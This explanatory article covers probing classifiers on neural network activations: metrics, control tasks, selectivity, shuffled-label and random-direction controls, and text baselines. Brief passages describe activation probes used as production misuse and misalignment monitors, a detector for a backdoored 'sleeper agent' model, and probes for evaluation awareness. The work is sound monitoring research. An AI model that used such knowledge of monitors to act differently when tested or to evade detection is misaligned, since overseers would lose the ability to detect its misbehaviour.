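# When a Simple Probe Succeeds at Reading a Model's Internal Representations, and How Control Baselines Test It

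## What a probe is and what its success can mean

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a chosen property from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries at a given point in its computation, such as whether a language model's internal state separates nouns from verbs or true sentences from false ones. Companies train them to monitor deployed models for signs of misuse. When a probe scores well, for example by getting 90% of test examples correct, the network may hold the property in a form that its later computation uses. But a probe can also score well because the answer was already obvious from the input, or because the probe was flexible enough to learn the answer by itself.

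### Layers, activations and the first probes

A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer before it, mixing in information from other tokens, until the last layer predicts the next token. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation. It is a vector in a space of d dimensions, where d is several thousand in large models. The activations a network produces for its inputs are, collectively, its representation of those inputs. The individual numbers have no labels saying what they mean, so we need a tool to interpret them.

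Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the linear probe its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a simple classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks, and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places at once without changing it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. A probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong, and the error fell at almost every block in between. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the categories easy to separate, so their separability in earlier layers was a by-product.

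Language researchers arrived at the same method by a different route. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a translation network to see how much syntax it had learned without having any built in. Several groups then probed vectors representing whole sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that this work flourished from 2016 to 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high probe accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the linguistic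 task.

The question now matters in practice because probes are cheap enough to run on live traffic. Checking every request with a second language model of similar size can double a company's costs, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that spot requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced in February 2026 that Anthropic was adding probes for cyber misuse alongside its Claude Opus 4.6 model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer and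 an investigative agent. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library whose probes can stop a reply before the model emits its next token.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of short factual sentences. (The experiment is invented, and so are its numbers.)

The researcher first has to choose which property to probe for, and this choice can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those for whether it was "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher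 who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

Next, the researcher writes 2,000 sentences in pairs, such as "The Nile flows through Egypt" and "The Nile flows through Peru", and labels each true or false. Pairing prevents the probe from succeeding by reading only the topic. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), a study of probes as monitors, also uses pairs. In three of its four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt appears once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that reads only the topic scores at chance.

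The researcher then freezes the model's weights, runs every sentence through the model, and saves one activation per sentence, perhaps from a middle layer at the final token. We call this activation h and assume it has 4,096 components. Kramár and colleagues also read a middle layer, but they keep the activation at every token of a prompt, and their simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens.

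Now the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang write the linear version as

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a table of weights with one row per possible label, and b holds one constant per label. The product Ah + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels this simplifies. Subtract the row for "false" from the row for "true", call the difference w, and do the same with the constants to get a single number c. The probability of "true" is then 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c)), so everything depends on one weighted sum of the components of h.

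A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts a hidden layer in between. With one such layer, and leaving out the constants as Hewitt and Liang do, the formula is

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where W₁ and W₂ are two tables of weights and g replaces every negative number with zero. That small step lets the probe learn rules that no weighted sum can express. Imagine that a sentence is true exactly when two components of h have the same sign. No linear probe can find this rule, and an MLP probe with a few hidden units can. The price is size. A linear probe for two labels needs about 4,100 numbers here, while an MLP probe with 100 hidden units needs about 410,000.

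Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to make the correct labels in the training examples as probable as possible. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem for a linear probe, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

Last, the researcher tests the probe on sentences it has not seen. The researcher trained it on 1,600 sentences and held back 400, keeping both members of each pair in the same set. This test is necessary even for a linear probe. With fewer training sentences than components, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only the held-out score is informative.

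### Accuracy, AUROC and R²

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It requires a threshold, the score above which the probe's answer counts as "true". Accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm has 99.9% accuracy.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three true sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only four out of six. The monitor that never raises an alarm gives every request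 the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A deployed monitor still needs a threshold, and the two kinds of error seldom matter equally. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

Some properties are numbers, like the latitude of a city that a text mentions. Probes for these properties are usually scored with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data, a probe can do worse than that and score below 0.

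### What 90% accuracy would show

Suppose the truth probe labels 360 of the 400 held-out sentences correctly, or 90%. Guessing would get about 200 right, and the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Yet Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low and has no general answer, because the score depends jointly on the probe, the probing data, the model and the model's training data. Belinkov also notes that papers took good scores as signs of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words. The words can refer to at least six distinct claims, and each claim needs its own test.

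The most modest claim is that the label is predictable, so the probe will get about nine in ten right on more sentences like these. Held-out data test this directly, as long as they resemble the cases that matter. A monitor may need nothing more, since an alarm can be useful even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in its prompt. The detector was a single direction, the difference between average activations on prompts where an assistant answers yes and prompts where it answers no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Those prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the detector's AUROC was above 0.99. Barez and colleagues still count evaluating a model's safety from probe results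 among the inappropriate uses of probing. That seems right, and consistent with their praise for the detector, because an alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one may only mean that the probe was too weak or was trained on the wrong property.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't establish how much of the task the probe learned itself and how much was already encoded in the representation. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity.

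A stronger claim is that the representation adds something to the input. Suppose a classifier that only counts the words in each sentence, without using the model, scores 88% on the same test. The activations then add two percentage points of accuracy, a gain that is hard to distinguish from zero with 400 sentences. Such comparisons need a baseline, a predictor that lacks the thing being tested. One baseline uses only the text. Another uses the same network before training, and it can be surprisingly strong. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

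In the strict sense of information theory, though, a layer cannot add information about the label that was not in the input, because it computes its activations from the layer below. It can only make the information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the picture's file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information than the image, but only the image would warn someone of the danger. The third claim is therefore that the property is easy to extract. Tests of this claim measure effort as well as accuracy: how complex a probe has to be, how many labelled examples it needs, or how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.

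If the 90% came from a linear probe, there is some direction w along which true sentences tend to lie further than false ones. People who say that truth "lies along a direction" usually also mean that a nonlinear probe would do little better and that the same direction would work for other sentences. Researchers can check both. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim of a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the property and dataset. The Othello case supports this, at least for the definition of the property.

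A probe's success doesn't show how much of the representation has to do with truth, and it could be very little. If each of the 4,096 components varied independently with variance 1, and the averages for true and false sentences lay 2.56 units apart along one direction, the best linear probe would be right 90% of the time, although truth would account for about 0.04% of the total variance. To find the share, one has to predict the activations from the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the usual decoding probe, and borrows the idea from neuroscience, where researchers routinely predict brain activity from the properties of a stimulus.

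Held-out accuracy cannot establish that the model uses the property, which is probably the claim most readers have in mind, because later layers may not use what a probe can read. The way to test that claim is to alter the activations and see whether the model's output changes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could often read a concept's category in Qwen3 14B, but changes along the directions identified this way only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

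The stronger of these claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A model might depend heavily on a property that accounts for a tiny share of the variance, or that no linear probe can find. A paper that says a model "encodes" something should therefore define the term, and a few now do. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, sets three conditions. A linear probe must recover the answer that the evidence supports. The same probe must give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Two control directions, one sham and one random, must stay at chance on both tests. The study then compares the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own yes-or-no replies. If the probe is much more accurate, it often reads the right answer from activations that lead the model to a wrong one.

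## Control tasks and the probe's capacity to learn the labels itself

A probe learns from labels that the researcher supplies, so it can learn distinctions that the network never made. How much it can learn this way depends on its capacity, meaning how many arbitrary labellings it could fit regardless of what the representation encodes. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover published an exact count that applies to linear probes.

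### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Take n activations with d components each, and give every activation one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Cover counted how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate, so that all the activations with one label lie on one side and the rest on the other. The answer is

2 · Σ (k = 0 to d−1) C(n−1, k)

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. In the plane, this only requires that no two points lie on the same line through the origin.

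Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Suppose we know the count N(n, d) for n points and add one more. For some of the existing labellings, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting that boundary slightly puts the point on either side, so each of these labellings turns into two. Each remaining labelling forces the new point onto one side and stays a single labelling. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is N(n, d−1). Therefore

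N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1)

A single point can take either label, so N(1, d) = 2, and repeating the step gives Cover's sum.

With four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, so a line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 labellings. We can check this by marking one side of the line "true" and rotating the line through a full turn. The line passes over each of the four points twice, and each pass changes one label, which gives 8 labellings.

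Most probes also have a constant term, so the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. This has the same effect as adding one dimension. In *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), the sum for this case runs up to k = d, which means a probe can fit at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points in the plane. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't fit are those that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

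When n is no larger than d, every labelling is separable. At n = 2d, exactly half are, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives from the same count. In high dimensions, the fraction falls sharply around that point. With 4,096 components and no constant, a linear probe can separate half of all labellings of 8,192 points, but only about five in a million labellings of 8,600 points. The fraction may be somewhat lower for real activations, because points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) attaches the same caveat to the theorem. For instance, a probe can never give different labels to two identical activations.

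If a coin toss decides each example's label, a probe that has merely fitted its training labels will get only about half of the held-out labels right, so testing on held-out data reveals the problem. The test doesn't reveal it when the held-out examples repeat something from training, as they nearly always do in language. For example, a probe that has only memorised each word's usual part of speech will do well on sentences that weren't in its training data.

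*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, illustrates the danger with a toy language. Linguists recognise three parts of speech in it, but the network's activations distinguish only two. If the activations also identify each word, a probe can memorise which words belong to the third class and score highly even though the network lacks that distinction. The post also compares the network to a camera. A neural network can learn to classify a camera's photographs, but this doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

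### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang designed their control task to measure this kind of memorisation. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "run", and its tokens are its individual occurrences in text. The real task is to predict each token's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they assign each word type a random tag, with common tags more likely, and every token of that type gets the same tag whatever the context. If "run" is assigned "adverb", it has that label in both "a morning run" and "they run fast". They then train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random labels.

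The tags are random, so no network can have encoded them in advance. The probe can still learn them, and because each word keeps its tag, it can label words from the training data correctly in new sentences. To do this, it has to identify the word from the activation and then output that word's tag. If s is the share of test tokens whose word occurred in training and c is the accuracy of guessing on the others, the best possible score is s + (1 − s)c. For example, with s = 95% and c = 10%, it would be 95.5%.

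Selectivity is the gap between a probe's score on the real task and its score on the control task. Hewitt and Liang want this gap to be large because a probe that does badly on the control task's random tags is less able to reach its score on the real task by memorising.

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, using 39,832 training sentences from newspapers. The MLP probe has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless stated otherwise.

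| Probe and setting | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, moving from a linear probe to an MLP adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the 0.1-point gain may reflect the MLP's greater capacity to memorise rather than information in ELMo's representations. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. Cover's count roughly explains why it doesn't memorise everything, since the text contains tens of thousands of distinct words, far more than twice the number of components in an activation. The MLP can exceed that limit because it has a hidden layer.

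Low selectivity shows that the MLP could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. The probes' errors give some indirect evidence. Hewitt and Liang inspected them by hand for ten probes of each kind and found that the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. From this handful of error patterns, they hypothesise that the MLP detects a sign of plurality and a sign of being a name separately and then combines them, which the linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP partly constructs the plural tag itself.

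### What makes a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restraining their probes. The most reliable for part-of-speech tagging was to make the probe much smaller. Limiting a linear probe to rank 10, so that it could use only ten weighted sums of the activation to choose among the 45 tags, lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. The default probes were evidently far larger than the task required.

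Training on less data also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. With only 4,000 or 400 training sentences, each word appears with its random tag fewer times, while the real tags follow more general patterns. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity at some strengths but not at others, so a researcher has to search for the right value.

Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training. Its effect was inconsistent. At 40%, it made the linear probe more selective and the MLP slightly less so. Stopping training early made little difference for part-of-speech tagging. Researchers usually apply such methods to shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that this isn't enough to make a probe selective. This is probably because a memorised list of words and tags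 creates hardly any gap, since the same words appear in the test sentences.

In their second, harder task, the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, such as the verb that a subject depends on. Because sentences differ in length, a randomly chosen position would not exist in every sentence, so the control task gives each word type one of three rules: the word attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Instead of a linear probe, they used a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their vectors' components.

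With default settings, the bilinear probe got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's running text reports 16.7, but that is the figure for the version with dropout.) The MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. The MLP with two hidden layers got 93.9% and 92.0%, a selectivity of 1.9.

Selectivity subtracts a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task, so it reflects the difference in difficulty between the tasks as well as the probe's capacity. The control requires the probe to recognise a word and apply one of three simple rules, whereas the real task depends on the structure of the whole sentence. Zero therefore has no special meaning on this scale, and selectivity can be negative even if ELMo's representations encode grammar. The most selective probe is also not always the best choice.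 After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8% on the real task, against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

### Comparing two layers

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang reproduced the finding and then added the control task. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The MLP probe showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.0% and selectivities of 4.5 and 8.8 on the first and second layers.

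The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify there. A probe could use that to gain a few tenths of a point even if the layer does not represent parts of speech any better. On the second layer, it would have to rely more on what the network had computed. Hewitt and Liang describe this as an alternative hypothesis, and they write in their blog post that the results reopen the question without confirming it.

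The pattern is also less uniform than the paper's text suggests. On the dependency task, the MLP's selectivity rose from −1.0 on the first layer to 1.4 on the second, but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 versus 6.2) and more than five points more accurate.

### An objection from an untrained network

Researchers who use control tasks assume that, because the labels are random, success on them must come from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* after getting results that seemed to contradict each other.

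To avoid using a separate probe, researchers studying GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, added 200 trainable vectors in front of the input and left the model's weights unchanged. With these vectors, the model itself outputs the part of speech as its next token. The researchers compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP probe, both on GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. The control task gave each distinct word a random tag.

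| Method | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Untrained copy, real tags (%) | Untrained copy, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, the prefix has the lowest selectivity, 19.8, against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the method most prone to learning the task itself. On the untrained copy, however, the prefix barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always answering with the most common tag, while the MLP reaches almost 48%, which suggests the prefix is the method least able to learn the task itself.

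Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing the two columns for random tags. Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The MLP's accuracy falls from 69.58% on the trained network to 45.71% on the untrained one, and the linear probe's falls from 48.75% to 35.76%. Training evidently made part of the control task easier, most likely recognising the word.

Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The linear probe's control accuracy (its real accuracy minus its selectivity) was 75.7% on this version, against 71.2% on the trained first layer. Mixing words together at random apparently leaves each word easier to recognise than trained layers do. So random weights can raise or lower control accuracy, depending on how easily the probe can tell which word a representation belongs to.

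This objection seems correct, though selectivity is still useful within limits. On ELMo's first layer, the linear and MLP probes read the same activations, so the gap between 71.2% and 92.8% comes from the probes. But the ranking of two probes may not carry over to another network, as the prefix shows. Comparisons between layers need even more caution. A layer that kept only a slightly noisy part-of-speech tag for each word, and not the word's identity, would be highly selective, partly because it held less information. Most people wouldn't call that a better representation. Reporting the real and control accuracies side by side is safer than reporting only their difference.

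Li and colleagues' MLP probe reads a learned mixture of all twelve layers, while their linear probe reads only the last one. Some of the difference in control accuracy between the two may therefore come from the layers rather than the MLP's hidden units.

Other proposals keep the original labels. A control function degrades the activations, and description-length measures count the bits the probe needs. In *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) used controls without a trained probe. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. A head may seem to track grammatical subjects when it only links words that often occur together. To detect this, they made control sentences in which one word had the wrong form, such as "introduction" for "introduced", and control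 labels that paired unrelated words. They then gave less weight to heads that also ranked high on the controls. The rate at which the top heads wrongly indicated a grammatical relation fell by about 12 percentage points in the model BERT and 13 in RoBERTa.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

Many papers from 2026 report a control that looks similar but tests something else. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the documents given to a language model were sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. For the 13 models in their control experiment, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, accuracy fell to an average of 0.332 (standard deviation 0.013). They take the difference as evidence that the probe depends on meaningful labels and does not simply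 separate arbitrary classes.

But a score of 0.332 is expected from any probe, even one with a hundred million weights. After a shuffle, a held-out example's label has no connection to its activation or to the training data, so nothing the probe learns in training can help it beat one third. The spread is also close to what guessing would give on 1,435 test cases, about 0.012. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang distinguished this kind of shuffle from their control task, which assigns a random label to each word type rather than each example so that the probe has something to memorise and reuse.

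A shuffled-label probe is still useful as a check for leaks. If it scores well above chance, something is wrong with the experiment, such as duplicates that appear in both the training and the test data with the same label. In this study, a baseline that used only word frequencies in the text scored 0.356, which is much better evidence that the real result did not come from something superficial.

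Random directions are an even weaker test of memorisation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary user conversations. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, and at the best layer its AUROC was above 0.7 in each of six models. As a control, they tested random directions, which had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer.

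A random direction isn't fitted to the labels, so its score doesn't measure how much a probe could have learned from them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is also nearly perpendicular to any given direction of interest. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent components, the best linear probe was right 90% of the time, but a typical random direction would have an AUROC of about 0.51 or 0.49. Every direction is also as likely to be drawn as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The average AUROC over many draws is therefore 0.5 for any data.

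Only the spread of the results is informative. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment the spread was narrow, which rules out that the two sets of prompts differ so much that nearly any direction separates them. The chosen direction could still track the prompts' topic or style.

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, give a clear example of a shortcut that shuffling labels cannot reveal. They probed models that answer questions about videos, to see whether the activations show that the evidence for an answer has already appeared on screen. Across nine tests, the probe's AUROC was between 0.722 and 0.985 with the real labels and between 0.484 and 0.578 with shuffled labels. But when they took all their "not ready" examples from before the evidence appeared, a predictor that knew only the elapsed time reached 0.950, so a probe could have succeeded by using time alone. Shuffling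 breaks the labels' connection with both time and the evidence, so the shuffled-label score would be near chance whichever of the two the probe had relied on.

Changing the examples helped. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took "not ready" clips from both before and after the evidence, the time-only predictor's score fell to 0.527, while their probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 across seven models.

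### Controls that keep the shortcut

A control can measure memorisation only if it gives the probe some feature to link to the labels. In Hewitt and Liang's task, this feature was the word's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) adapts the idea to position in a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer.

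They worked with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. For each token in a reasoning chain, they copied the model's activation into a second run, in which they prompted the model to answer immediately without showing its steps. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation alone. They kept all activations from the same question together when splitting the data, so no chain appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe's average AUROC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

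A probe could beat chance by detecting an activation's position in the chain, without reading anything about the solution, because early activations recover the answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this shortcut.

In the origin control, each position in the chain gets one random label, shared by all activations at that position across questions. For example, the twentieth token might be labelled "recovering" in every chain and the twenty-first "failed". Position replaces the word type used by Hewitt and Liang, and the probe can apply the labels it memorises to new questions. The control probes reached an AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen. Subtracting these from the real results leaves a selectivity of 0.221 and 0.197, measured here in AUROC instead of accuracy.

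The within-position control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the twentieth token were labeled as recovering, 30% still are, but the shuffle randomizes which questions they come from. The probe can succeed only by learning how common that label is at each position. It reached 0.552 and 0.532 on this control, so selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

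The origin control measures how well a linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels for positions, and its score of 0.6 is clearly better than chance. The within-position control measures how much the probe gains from the real link between position and success, which is only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. Position therefore explains little of the main result. A plain shuffle across the whole dataset could not have shown this, because it would also have removed the link with position.

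The averages don't show that Qwen's probe failed on a task about judging causes. It scored 0.524, which was 0.021 below the origin control and 0.042 below the within-position control. The origin control may also understate how much a probe could memorise, because the control probes used whatever penalty on large weights had worked best for the real labels. A different penalty might have suited the random labels better.

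These controls are also specific to their data. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied a probe trained on one task to another, they had to drop the origin control, because each task had its own random labels and learning one set could not help predict the other. The within-position control could still be used, because early positions might recover more often in both tasks. Its AUROC across tasks was 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

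Neither control detects every shortcut. Suppose activations at digits recover the answer more often than activations at commas. A probe that recognised digits would do well on the real labels and badly on both position controls, so it would appear highly selective. Hewitt and Liang's original design, which gives each distinct token its own random label, could test for this.

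## Baselines from text, input embeddings and untrained models

A control task keeps the network's activations and changes the labels, whereas most baselines replace the activations with something simpler and keep the labels, the train–test split and usually the type of classifier. Each baseline tests a different rival explanation for the probe's success.

| Baseline | What changes | What a clear lead over it rules out | What remains possible |
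|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The classifier gets no input and always gives the most common label | The probe only exploits unequal label frequencies | Any cue in the text |
| Surface features | It gets a few numbers, such as the text's length | Those features explain the score | Telltale words |
| Word counts | It gets the words without their order | Individual words explain the score | Word order, context |
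| Input embeddings | It gets the trained word vectors from before the first layer | Word meanings explain the score | Context |
| Neighbouring words | It gets the words around the target | Nearby words are enough for this classifier | More distant words, or a better encoding of the near ones |
| Random projection | It gets a few random weighted sums of each activation | Almost any view of the activations separates the labels | Any cue in the text |
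| Matched control | The comparison examples have the same frequency, length and so on | The matched traits explain the score | Traits that nobody matched |
| Untrained network | It gets activations from random weights | Architecture and word identity explain the score | Training improved the encoding of context in general |

### Ten emotions and their words

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for emotions. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry". Another description, labeled "afraid", begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", so the wording itself reveals the label. They averaged each description's activations over its tokens, trained a linear probe at each layer and held back 20% of the descriptions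 for testing. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Lead of the layer-11 probe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 53.6 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 54.5 | 9.1 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 | 9.0 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 | – |

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. A logistic regression on these weighted counts is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, and here it accounts for about five-sixths of the probe's margin over chance.

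The word counts and the input embeddings score almost the same, probably because they contain similar information. Every token has a fixed vector before the first layer, and the average of these vectors reflects which tokens a description contains but not their order. The trained vectors also encode which words have similar meanings, but this evidently didn't help much.

The remaining 9-point lead amounts to about 72 of the 800 test descriptions. The sampling error of the difference is at most 2.5 points, too small to explain the lead. The lead probably comes from descriptions like the one about the broken window, where no single word names the emotion. It also depends on which emotions are compared. When Bollepally and colleagues trained separate classifiers for pairs of emotions, the probe beat the word counts by 10.5 points on furious versus grateful (98.0% against 87.5%) but lost by 1.1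 points on afraid versus terrified (60.3% against 61.4%).

### Choosing a text baseline that could win

A probe's margin over a text baseline means little if the baseline is weak, so it helps to try several baselines and report the best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for unsafe prompts, trains text classifiers on the same folds as its probes, using single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, or character count alone. The classifier trained on character sequences does best, so the paper uses it as the baseline.

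Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tests whether a probe can predict, before a model has written anything, if it will answer correctly, answer wrongly or refuse. The paper compares the probe with four text baselines, which use word counts, numerical features of the question, its subject area and a rough difficulty category. In distinguishing Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers from its refusals, always guessing "wrong answer" is 73.2% accurate. The probe easily beats this, and it beats the strongest text baseline by 7.4 points. For predicting correct answers, its lead over the strongest text baseline is only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between folds. Kazei notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the text score is the best from only four baselines.

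The lead was larger for Llama 3.2 3B, where a correctness probe beat the text baselines by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two trivia datasets.

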